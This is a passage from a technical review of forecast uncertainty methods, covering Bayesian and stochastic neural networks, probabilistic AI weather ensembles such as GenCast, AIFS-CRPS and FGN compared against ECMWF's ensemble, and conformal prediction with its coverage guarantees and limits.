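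The figures also suggest that the two-layer ensemble's 95% intervals contained only roughly 44% of outcomes. This estimate assumes that the CRPS values are totals over the six years, as their size suggests. The ensemble's root mean squared error was 57.5. With normal errors of that size, the total CRPS would be about 195 for a forecast with the right standard deviation and about 275 for a point forecast. The Bayesian networks and the linear model all scored close to 195. The ensemble scored 230, which corresponds to a forecast standard deviation of about 17. The calculation also assumes equally large errors everywhere, but it agrees with the published maps, on which McDermott and Wikle found the ensemble's standard deviations unrealistically low.

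The compression explains part of the shortfall. The 15 patterns captured 80% of the variance in soil moisture. If moisture at a typical location has a standard deviation of 60, the remaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 27. Even a perfect forecast of the pattern weights would omit this variation.

The grid has over 1,000 cells, but a dry spring affects hundreds of them at once, so the six test years are closer to six observations than to 6,000. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still do better in all six years about one time in 32. The differences in squared error between two and three layers are far too small to mean anything, and even the 6% gap between the linear model and the two-layer ensemble could come from one unusual year.

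The gap in CRPS between the ensembles and their Bayesian versions is more convincing, because it has a known cause and appears with one, two and three layers. But all three comparisons use the same six years, so they aren't independent evidence. The results also don't show how often the Bayesian intervals contained the outcome, and six years would be too few to estimate this reliably. Intervals with a true coverage of 80% would contain all six outcomes for a given location about 26% of the time.

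### A simulation with no gain

McDermott and Wikle also ran both versions on a more complicated Lorenz-96 system, with 18 slowly changing variables, each linked to 20 fast ones that were withheld from the models. The observations were noisy, skewed transformations of the slow variables. The models forecast three steps ahead and were tested on the last 75 of 510 steps.

Here the Bayesian version did not improve on the plain ensemble. With seven layers, its CRPS was 3873.87, against 3872.72 for the plain ensemble, and its squared error was slightly higher (79.08 against 76.00). The linear model did much worse on both measures, with a CRPS of 4557.78 and a squared error of 100.12.

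One likely reason is that this experiment used no compression. There were only 18 variables, so the models forecast all of them directly, and the Bayesian version had no lost detail to restore. The CRPS also barely differed between the networks. The one-layer ensemble's squared error was 9% higher than the seven-layer ensemble's, but its CRPS was only 0.1% higher.

A Bayesian output stage therefore seems more useful the more uncertainty the ensemble leaves out. Before adding one, a forecaster could compare the ensemble's spread with its errors on held-out data. If the spread is already large enough to account for those errors, the extra modelling may add little.

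### A network that supplies the dynamics

In the echo state models, the statistical part is a regression on top of the network. *Deep Integro-Difference Equation Models for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (Zammit-Mangion and Wikle, 2019) instead starts from a statistical model of how heat moves through the sea and uses a network for the one part that is hard to specify.

On a grid, the model is

$$Y_{t+1} = K(Y_t, Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2})\,Y_t + \eta_t, \qquad Z_t = H_t Y_t + \varepsilon_t$$

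where $Y_t$ is the true temperature map on day $t$ and $Z_t$ the observations, which may be noisy and have gaps. The matrix $H_t$ picks out the observed cells. Each row of $K$ makes tomorrow's temperature in one cell a weighted average of today's temperatures around a nearby point. The position of that point depends on the current, and the spread of the weights on how much the water mixes. The error $\eta_t$ is correlated between neighbouring cells.

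The current and the mixing change from day to day, so older versions of the model had to estimate them again for each period. Zammit-Mangion and Wikle trained a convolutional network, the kind used for images, to infer them from the last three maps, much as a person can tell which way a cloud is moving from three photographs. Their data were 76,000 short sequences of daily maps from 19 zones of the North Atlantic. They used maximum likelihood in two stages. In the first, they fitted the network as if the errors in different cells were uncorrelated. An earlier network by Emmanuel de Bezenac and colleagues made similar forecasts but was deterministic and needed complete maps.

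Suppose four adjacent cells, from west to east, are at 14, 18, 16 and 15 degrees today, and we want to forecast the third cell's temperature tomorrow. If the current moves water one cell east per day, the weights might be 0.8 for the second cell and 0.1 for each cell beside it, giving a forecast of 17.4 degrees. Without a current, the same weights centred on the third cell give 16.1. If $\eta_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and the current is known, the 95% interval is about ±1.0 degrees. If both cases are equally plausible, the total standard deviation is 0.82 degrees and the interval widens to about ±1.6.

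The forecasts come from an ensemble Kalman filter, which carries this kind of doubt forward automatically:

1. Keep a few dozen possible versions of the recent maps.
2. Let the network infer the current and mixing separately for each version.
3. Move each version forward one day and add a random error map.
4. When new observations arrive, adjust every version towards them, by more where the versions disagree and the observations are precise.

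With so few versions and over 12,000 numbers in each, distant cells can seem related by chance. The filter therefore has to reduce the correlations between them, which Zammit-Mangion and Wikle found essential for realistic forecasts.

They report that the one-day forecasts were accurate and calibrated. However, they created the test observations by adding noise and gaps to complete maps, which made the filter's assumptions about measurement easier to get right than they would be with real satellite data. The filter also treats the trained weights as known, so the intervals leave out weight uncertainty.

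The network was trained on sea temperature, but it could also forecast rain. Without retraining, it predicted weather radar images of Sydney ten minutes ahead about as well as methods that estimated the movement from the radar data. Rain clouds and warm water both drift and spread, so a network that has learned to recognise motion in one can recognise it in the other.

Networks can also estimate the parameters of a statistical model. Wikle and Zammit-Mangion describe a 2021 study in which Amanda Lenzi and colleagues did this for models of extreme temperatures, because the likelihood of such models is too hard to compute. The uncertainty about future extremes then comes from the statistical model, and the network is used only to fit that model.

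### A small stochastic network fitted afterwards

The methods so far require a forecaster to build the hybrid from the start. Sun and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling*, instead attach a small statistical model to a network that someone has already trained. They remove its final output step, take the numbers from its last hidden layer as inputs $x$, and fit a second network to held-out data. The second network has a random error in every layer:

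$$Y_1 = b_1 + w_1 x + e_1, \qquad y = b_2 + w_2\,\psi(Y_1) + e_2$$

Here $\psi$ is the usual nonlinear function and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are normal errors. A lasso penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero. Given $Y_1$, each equation is a linear regression, so statisticians' formulas for the uncertainty in regression weights apply. Sun and Liang pass that uncertainty from layer to layer to get a variance $\hat\Sigma(x)$ for the forecast. They then add the average squared residual $\hat\varsigma^2$, which gives the 95% interval

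$$\hat\mu(x) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\Sigma(x) + \hat\varsigma^2}$$

Sun and Liang prove that the coverage converges to the stated level as the held-out data grow. They assume that the true relationship is a sparse network of this kind with known error variances, and that new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

The theorem as written also gives the probability that the interval contains the true mean $\mu(x)$, when it should give the probability that it contains a new outcome. With unlimited data, $\hat\mu(x)$ would equal the true mean, but the interval would still extend 1.96 error standard deviations on each side, so it would contain the mean almost 100% of the time. The stated 95% makes sense only for a new outcome, which is what a forecaster needs to predict, and only if the errors are normal.

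They tested the method on ten standard datasets with 90% intervals, averaging the results over ten random splits. They compared it with split conformal prediction, which adds a fixed margin to the original network's forecast, based on the size of its errors on held-out data. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Coverage, stochastic network | Coverage, conformal | Change in width |
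|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 345 | 90.1% | 90.7% | −25% |
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | 88.3% | 89.1% | −8% |
| Bike rentals | 10,886 | 89.8% | 89.8% | −5% |
| Song release years | 515,345 | 90.6% | 90.0% | −8% |

The stochastic network's intervals were narrower on all ten datasets, and its coverage was always between 88% and 91%. Part of the advantage comes from better point forecasts, because some of the original networks were badly overfitted. On the liver data, for example, a network with over 100,000 weights had 138 training examples. The stochastic network learns a new forecast from a second set of examples of the same size, whereas the conformal method uses that set only to measure errors.

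The good coverage also comes partly from tuning. Sun and Liang chose the strength of the penalty so that coverage in cross-validation on the held-out data was as close as possible to 90%. When they removed the penalty on the crime data, coverage fell to 29%. Without it, the second network had about 2,000 weights and fewer than 800 examples, so it could overfit, and $\hat\varsigma^2$ comes from the same examples used to fit the network. The residuals of a second network can therefore still be too small, and the penalty is needed to control this.

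The method also works for classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, it reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.7% to 1.1%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 4.4%. But Guo and colleagues had reached 1.3% with temperature scaling on a 110-layer network, so the size of the advantage may depend on the set-up. The cross-entropy was nearly the same for both corrections, at 1.052 and 1.049.

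## Can random inputs inside the network generate whole futures?

Sun and Liang's second network draws random errors in every layer, but its output is an interval for one number. Weather forecasters also need to predict combinations of values, such as the path of a storm or the rain that falls on a river basin over several days. Some weather networks now take random numbers as an extra input. Each run with new random numbers produces a different future for the whole globe, and a set of these runs forms an ensemble.

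### Half a storm in two places

Most of the first AI weather models were deterministic networks trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain tomorrow on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other town dry. The table shows the total squared error for both towns.

| Forecast for A and B | If the storm hits A | If it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
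| 40 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 mm and 20 mm | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The best forecast under squared error is half a storm in each town, which is certain to be wrong. Choosing one town scores no better than forecasting a dry day everywhere, because a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the missed rain and once for the false rain. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* that this "double penalty" leads to smoother forecasts as the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) increases.

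The smoothing is visible on maps. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast, a deterministic network from Google DeepMind, produced a blurred humidity map one day ahead and a blurrier one 15 days ahead.

Calculating with averages can also give wrong results. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero but the average speed is 10 metres per second. GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low on average for this reason.

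### Perturbing the starting state

Weather centres used ensembles long before neural networks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting states, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and it also adds random changes to the model. This ensemble, ENS, is the usual benchmark for AI models. A forecaster can also get 50 different forecasts from a deterministic network by feeding it 50 perturbed starting states.

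The spread of those forecasts may be too small. The starting states in the training data also contain errors, and a network trained on squared error learns to average over those errors.

Suppose the storm will hit A if it is now north of a certain line and B if it is south. The best estimate puts it exactly on the line, with a normally distributed error. A physics-based model started from many perturbed positions sends the storm to A in half the runs, so its forecasts of rainfall at A have the correct standard deviation of 20 mm. For each perturbed position, the network returns 40 mm multiplied by the probability that the storm is really north of the line. If the perturbations are as large as the true error, these forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 40 mm, with a standard deviation of only 11.5 mm.

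Tiny errors in the starting state grow extremely fast in thunderstorms, then spread outwards, and after about two weeks they affect the weather everywhere. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models for it in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They shrank ECMWF's usual perturbations to 0.1% of their size and ran each model five times from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America.

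In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between runs grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. Two deterministic networks, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast came closest, but its growth came from numerical noise and, unlike in the physics-based model, did not follow the rain. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

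They think the training data are probably the cause. The starting states in those data contain errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in this test, so a network has no examples of how tiny errors grow.

This is only weak evidence about the spread of everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are much larger. After about 48 hours, uncertainty grew at a similar rate in every model. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that failing to reproduce the butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, although it might matter in rare situations such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent.

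Tests with perturbations of realistic size are more relevant. Price and colleagues started GraphCast from perturbed states and had to add extra perturbations to improve the spread. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to the typical error of its average should be close to 1, but it was consistently lower. If the errors are normal, a ratio of 0.8 means that a 95% interval contains only about 88% of outcomes. Perturbed GraphCast had a better CRPS than ENS on only 27% of the quantities tested, where CRPS is a score for the whole predictive distribution.

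Bülte and colleagues found a similar result with a different network, Pangu-Weather. They perturbed it in three ways, and all three understated the uncertainty (cited in Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*).

### From noise to weather in small steps

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to real weather data and train a network to remove it. A forecast then works as follows:

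1. Start with a map of pure random noise.
2. Let the network remove a little of the noise, using the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier as a guide. Repeat until no noise is left.
3. Add the result to the current weather to get the state 12 hours ahead.
4. Use that state as the new starting point, and repeat 30 times to reach 15 days.
5. Start again with new noise to get another possible future.

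The network is also trained to remove noise by minimizing squared error, so removing it all in one step would produce the same half-storms as before. Removing it in many small steps avoids this, because each step makes the next estimate less ambiguous.

To see how, let the storm's location be +1 for A and −1 for B. The noisy candidate $z$ is that location plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best squared-error estimate of the location is $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. The table shows one run in which an ideal network starts at $z = 8$ and moves $z$ towards its own estimate as the noise level falls.

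| Noise level $\sigma$ | Candidate $z$ | Estimated location | Share of the storm at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.00 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 3 | 2.52 | 0.27 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

The first estimate puts about half a storm in each town, but the starting noise happens to lean towards A, and that lean grows until the whole storm is in A. A run that starts with a negative $z$ ends in B, so half of all runs end in each town.

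### Noise trained on the CRPS

ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS gets from noise to forecast in a single pass through the network. AIFS stands for Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System. A training step with two ensemble members works like this:

1. Start both members from the same weather.
2. For each member, draw separate random numbers at every point of the network's internal grid. A small extra network turns them into factors that rescale and shift the values inside each of the main layers.
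3. Forecast six hours ahead with both members.
4. Compare the two forecasts with the real weather, and adjust the weights.

Later in training, the members run for up to 72 hours on their own forecasts before the comparison. The loss is close to a version of the CRPS for small ensembles. For members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$$

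The first part penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards distance between the members. Two members that both forecast 20 mm at town A always score 20. If each member independently forecasts either 40 mm or nothing, they score 0 when they differ, and 0 or 40 with equal probability when they agree. Their average score is 10, so the loss favours members that forecast a whole storm or none over members that forecast half a storm.

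Under this formula, if one member of a two-member ensemble is exactly right, the other can take any value without raising the score. Lang and colleagues prevent this by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS. If the other member is 100 units off, it then adds 1.25 to the loss.

Google DeepMind's functional generative network, or FGN, also trains on the CRPS but adds the noise differently. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, draw just 32 random numbers for each member at each time step and use the same 32 everywhere on the globe. The numbers rescale and shift the values inside the network, which has the same effect as changing its weights:

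$$\theta = \theta^* + \Delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the average weights, $\varepsilon$ is the list of 32 random numbers, and $\Delta$ is a matrix, learned in training, that turns these numbers into changes to the weights.

Training on the CRPS fits the random weights to the variation in outcomes. A Bayesian neural network also has random weights, but they represent uncertainty about which weights are right. To account for that uncertainty, Alet and colleagues train four networks separately and take the same number of futures from each. GenCast and AIFS-CRPS each use one set of trained weights, so they don't account for it.

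All three are still stochastic models, so intervals taken from their simulated futures are model-based.

### How they compare with ENS

In the table, a target is one combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time.

| Network | Compared with | Test period | CRPS | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ENS | 2019 | better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets | about right |
| AIFS-CRPS | ENS | February to September 2024 | mostly 5–20% better above the surface | often too large outside the tropics |
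| FGN | GenCast | 2023 | better on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average | about right |

The published version of the GenCast paper puts its share at 97.2%, according to Nature Asia.

These shares overstate the evidence because the 1,320 targets are far from independent. Temperatures at neighboring heights are closely related, and so are five-day and six-day forecasts. The size of the improvement is more informative. GenCast's largest gains over ENS were 10–30%, often within the first three to five days.

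In the GenCast comparison, Price and colleagues also judged the two systems against different estimates of the true weather. They compared ENS with ECMWF's operational analysis and GenCast with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Alet and colleagues later judged both systems against the operational analysis for 2023 and report that GenCast kept its advantage, though its calibration was slightly worse than in the original tests. FGN's figures are relative to GenCast, so the evidence for its advantage over ENS is partly indirect.

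AIFS-CRPS sometimes scored worse than ENS in the stratosphere, to which the training loss gave little weight. Its finer-grid version predicted rainfall better than ENS for about the first eight days but worse towards the end of the 15-day forecast, probably because its spread was too small.

### Daily intervals and a three-day total

All the CRPS results so far judge one value at a time. Suppose a river floods if more than 75 mm of rain falls in three days, and two ensembles each give four equally likely futures:

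| Future | Ensemble 1, daily rain (mm) | Total | Ensemble 2, daily rain (mm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 30, 10, 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20, 0, 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10, 30, 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 20, 10 | 30 |

On each day, both ensembles contain the values 0, 10, 20 and 30, so their daily intervals, CRPS and coverage are identical whatever the weather turns out to be. But the first ensemble gives a 25% chance of a flood and the second gives none. The daily distributions, called marginals, don't determine the joint distribution, which also describes how the values on different days are related.

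A forecaster with an ensemble of complete futures can add up the rain in each one and take the prediction interval from the totals. GenCast, AIFS-CRPS and FGN all produce such futures by feeding each predicted state back in as the start of the next step, as DeepAR does for its sample paths. If a future has a slow-moving storm on Monday, its weather on Tuesday starts from that storm.

The same problem arises across space. To test for this, Price and colleagues took the average or the maximum of each variable over circular regions between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across, and computed the CRPS of the result. GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of targets for averages and 97.6% for maxima. Perturbed GraphCast beat ENS on 23.9% for averages and 7.0% for maxima, and in the temperature test it fell further behind as the regions got larger.

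They also converted forecast winds into power at 5,344 wind farms and added up the power within regions. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than ENS's for the first two days and 10–20% better from day two to day four. The conversion used a simplified formula, so the gain for a real grid operator could differ. Both tests combine values at a single moment, so they don't directly check totals over several days.

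### How training on single values can give coherent maps

FGN's loss compares only single values, whereas GenCast is trained on the whole map at once. Even so, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima.

The loss does not guarantee this. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on either town A or town B, and a network uses a single random number to decide where it goes. One rule sends the storm to A if the number is positive and to B if it is negative. Another puts a storm in both towns if the number is positive and in neither if it is negative. Each town gets 40 mm half the time under both rules, so the CRPS for each town is the same. But the total for the two towns should always be 40 mm, and the second rule gives either 0 or 80 mm.

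Alet and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that the network's structure favours the first kind of rule. Each forecast step has about 87 million output values, but for a given starting state only 32 random numbers can change them. These numbers act through the same factors at every location, so the network can't adjust each town separately. The easiest way to get all the individual values right may be to learn how they vary together, for example when one storm's position changes.

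The experiments give this explanation some support. In its later training, FGN forecasts up to eight steps ahead, which could also encourage coherent maps, since an impossible state would probably lead to bad forecasts later. But a smaller version with one network and only single-step training still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the extra networks and longer training can't be the main explanation.

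FGN's humidity forecasts high in the atmosphere can contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force nearby places to vary together when they shouldn't. One of their trained networks also produced unstable forecasts on the validation data, so they replaced it with one trained from a different random seed.

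AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise at every point of its internal grid, so it lacks FGN's tight constraint. In early versions, small-scale variation built up in fields that should be smooth, and pressure contours became wiggly many days into the forecast. Lang and colleagues largely fixed this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the forecast change to it.

A loss can also score patterns directly. Chen and colleagues describe how NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning from Google, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 split each map into waves of different lengths and apply the CRPS to those as well. But matching the strength of the waves doesn't ensure realistic behaviour over time. Chen and colleagues compared four AI ensembles. Three of them, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and the operational version of AIFS-CRPS, had about the right amount of wind energy at each scale but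 did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, so the result may not hold for other weather.

### What runs in late 2026

ECMWF moved AIFS-CRPS into daily operation in 2025 under the name AIFS ENS, alongside the physics-based ensemble. Version 2 replaced the first version on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the system produces 51 futures, each 15 days long, four times a day on a grid of about 31 kilometres. On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF stopped running the experimental models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet.

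Version 2 also replaces the earlier loss with a new "multi-scale" one. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this and other changes reduced artefacts and improved the structure of the weather at different scales.

Google has a version of GenCast in its WeatherNext family of operational models. It also publishes cyclone forecasts from an experimental extension of FGN.

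The most detailed evaluation of AIFS ENS covers version 1 from March 2024 through February 2025. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%. When checked against weather station measurements, AIFS ENS was better than the physics-based ensemble for temperature at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast, but worse for wind speed near the ground.

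AIFS ENS had too much spread for a range of variables above the surface, the opposite of the problem with perturbed deterministic networks. Lang and Magnusson think the starting states are the likely cause. AIFS ENS started from the same perturbed states as ENS, and ECMWF had enlarged those perturbations to suit a model with larger errors.

Training may also have contributed. Both members started from a single best estimate of the weather, so the noise had to account for errors in that estimate as well. Perturbing the starting state of a forecast then counts some of that uncertainty twice. ECMWF lists the unperturbed analysis as the starting state for version 2, which would remove this double counting if it applies to all 51 futures.

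Evidence on extremes is mixed. Price and colleagues considered a user preparing for a heatwave that sets a seven-year high, where preparing costs a twentieth of the loss from being unprepared. Over a year of forecasts, following GenCast benefited this user 1.9 times as much as following ENS. For a user preparing for tropical cyclones at a hundredth of the loss, GenCast's benefit was 11% higher than ENS's one day ahead and 106% higher five days ahead. With 50 futures, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so the cyclone user has to prepare whenever a single future shows a cyclone. Fast networks could give such users finer probabilities by generating more futures. FGN generates one in just under a minute on a single specialised chip, about an eighth of the time GenCast takes.

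Seven-year highs are still within the range of the training data. Physics-based models outperform AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes, according to the title of a study cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026).

Lang and Magnusson describe two events from April 2025. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ECMWF ensembles indicated early that an extreme event was possible, but both forecast too little rain, and AIFS ENS forecast less than the physics-based ensemble. One likely reason is that its grid is coarser than the physics-based model's, which is about 9 kilometres. In a French heatwave two weeks later, AIFS ENS was closer to the observed temperatures than the physics-based ensemble.

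Version 2 may have the opposite fault in some places. In a reply on the *AIFS Single v2 and AIFS ENS v2* forum page, ECMWF staff noted some more extreme outliers over the western tropical Pacific.

These systems also depend on physics-based models for their starting states. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in 2026, the analysis that AIFS starts from changed too. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS version 1, with its weights unchanged, had temperature errors near the ground up to 20% larger when started from the new analysis. ECMWF had to retrain the networks partly on data from the new system and release both upgrades on the same day.

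## Can an interval be valid without an error model?

The intervals from a stochastic weather network are reliable only if the network has learned the right distribution of outcomes. Conformal prediction doesn't require this. It leaves the network deterministic, measures its errors on held-out data, and uses one of those errors as the margin around each forecast. The coverage guarantee holds for any network and any error distribution, as long as the new case is interchangeable with the held-out ones.

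In lecture slides, Candès (2022) credits conformal prediction to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, and to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Lee and Scholtes also used held-out errors, but their proof of correct coverage applies only to large samples, while conformal prediction works with as few as 19 errors.

### Nineteen errors and a 90% interval

Suppose the courier firm trains a network to forecast delivery times and keeps back 19 deliveries that the network never sees. Split conformal prediction then works as follows:

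1. Compute the absolute error of the forecast for each of the $n = 19$ held-out deliveries.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, this is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.
4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

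If the three largest errors are 12, 14 and 23 minutes, the 18th smallest is 14. A delivery forecast to take 35 minutes then gets an interval of 21 to 49 minutes.

A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, step 3 selects a position past the end of the list, so the method returns an infinite interval.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires only that the 19 held-out errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same 20 values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Leaving ties aside:

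1. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors.
2. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19. This happens when its rank is 18 or lower.
3. The probability of that is $18/20$, or 90%.

For any number of held-out errors, the same argument gives

$$P(\text{outcome in interval}) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

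The $+1$ matters in small samples. With 20 held-out errors, the formula selects the 19th smallest, whereas taking 90% of 20 would select the 18th, which gives a coverage of only $18/21$, or 86%.

The proof assumes nothing about the network except that it was trained without the held-out data. A poor network makes large errors, so its interval is wide.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 deliveries that the firm might have held out. A set may happen to contain unusually small errors, which make the interval too narrow, and there is about an 8% chance that the interval's true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 held-out errors, the true coverage would typically be within one percentage point of 90%.

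### Other scores, and sets of categories

The interval above has the same width for every delivery. But the proof uses only the ranks of the errors, so it works for any score $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly an outcome $y$ fits the forecast for input $x$. The prediction set then contains every $y$ whose score is no larger than the selected held-out score, $\hat q$. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the score the most important choice in the method, because a bad one gives valid but uselessly large sets.

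If the network outputs a lower quantile $l(x)$ and an upper quantile $u(x)$, the usual score is

$$s(x, y) = \max\{\,l(x) - y,\; y - u(x)\,\}$$

This is the distance by which an outcome falls outside the network's own interval, and it is negative for outcomes inside. Suppose a network gives 15 to 21 degrees on a calm day and 10 to 26 on a stormy one, and $\hat q$ is 1.5. The corrected intervals are 13.5 to 22.5 and 8.5 to 27.5 degrees. If the network's intervals had been too wide, $\hat q$ would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them. The correction gives the intervals the coverage guarantee that quantile regression lacks on its own.

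For a network that predicts a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the score can be the absolute error divided by $\sigma(x)$. The interval is then $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$.

For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability the network gave the true category. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the prediction set contains every category whose probability is at least 0.2. With the earlier probabilities of 0.67 for dry, 0.24 for rain and 0.09 for snow, the set is "dry or rain". An overconfident classifier often gives the true category a very low probability, which raises $\hat q$ and makes the sets larger. The sets therefore reach their target coverage even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

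### Average coverage and coverage for each input

The guarantee so far is for marginal coverage, the average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its weakness with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, if enough of the patients are older. Each patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance that the range is right for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

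A conformal interval with a constant margin would also contain too few of the stormy outcomes at weather station B.

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which an interval with correct marginal coverage is misleading. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a disc of radius 2.15, and slicing it at a given $x$ gives an interval for $y$. At $x = 0$, this interval is ±2.15 and contains 97% of outcomes. At $x = 2$, it is ±0.78 and contains 56%. When $|x|$ exceeds 2.15, it is empty. Since $x$ carries no information about $y$, the sensible 90% interval is ±1.64 at every $x$.

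A forecaster who knows which groups matter can calibrate the intervals for each one separately, for example with one list of errors for calm days and another for stormy days. Each group then has its own coverage guarantee but needs its own held-out data.

No useful method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input without further assumptions. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman. If a method has 95% conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every such input. The argument compares two worlds that the data can't tell apart:

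1. Suppose the method has 1,000 past observations. Choose a range of inputs so narrow that an observation falls in it one time in a million. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 did.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only inside this range, where outcomes are spread evenly over a stretch of length $M$.
3. The past data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method almost always returns the same interval.
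4. To contain 95% of outcomes in the second world, that interval must cover about 95% of the stretch on average. Since $M$ can be any size, the expected length has no upper limit.

The argument fails for an input such as the day of the week, because each value occurs many times in the data.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of that group. With normal errors, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. The requirement is easier to meet if it applies only to certain groups, such as patients who resemble one another.

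Another option is to assume something about the data. Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows, if the distribution changes smoothly with the input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a 2024 method that gets approximate conditional coverage by assuming the scores follow a mixture distribution. Both guarantees for individual inputs depend on the kind of assumption that distribution-free methods were meant to avoid.

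### When the order of the data matters

Time series usually break exchangeability. If a network's errors grow every month, next month's error is always larger than the 19 before it, so a 90% interval built from those 19 misses every time. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unexpected shift can also make a prediction set miss with probability close to one, because the forecaster has to issue the set before seeing the outcome.

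Weighting the held-out errors can help with some changes in the data. If next winter will have more storms than the held-out period, the forecaster can give errors from stormy days more weight. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the outcome still depends on the input in the same way. If that relationship drifts, the forecaster can give recent errors more weight, although nobody knows in advance how quickly older errors become outdated.

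A company with many similar series can treat each whole series as one exchangeable unit. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) adapts a 2021 method of this kind to 12-month forecasts. Each month gets a 99.2% interval, so that all 12 outcomes fall inside their intervals with at least 90% probability. This takes at least 119 held-out series, because each series supplies one error for each month.

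### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether and correct the interval as outcomes arrive. If $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, the interval at time $t$ uses an adjusted share $\alpha_t$, which changes after each outcome:

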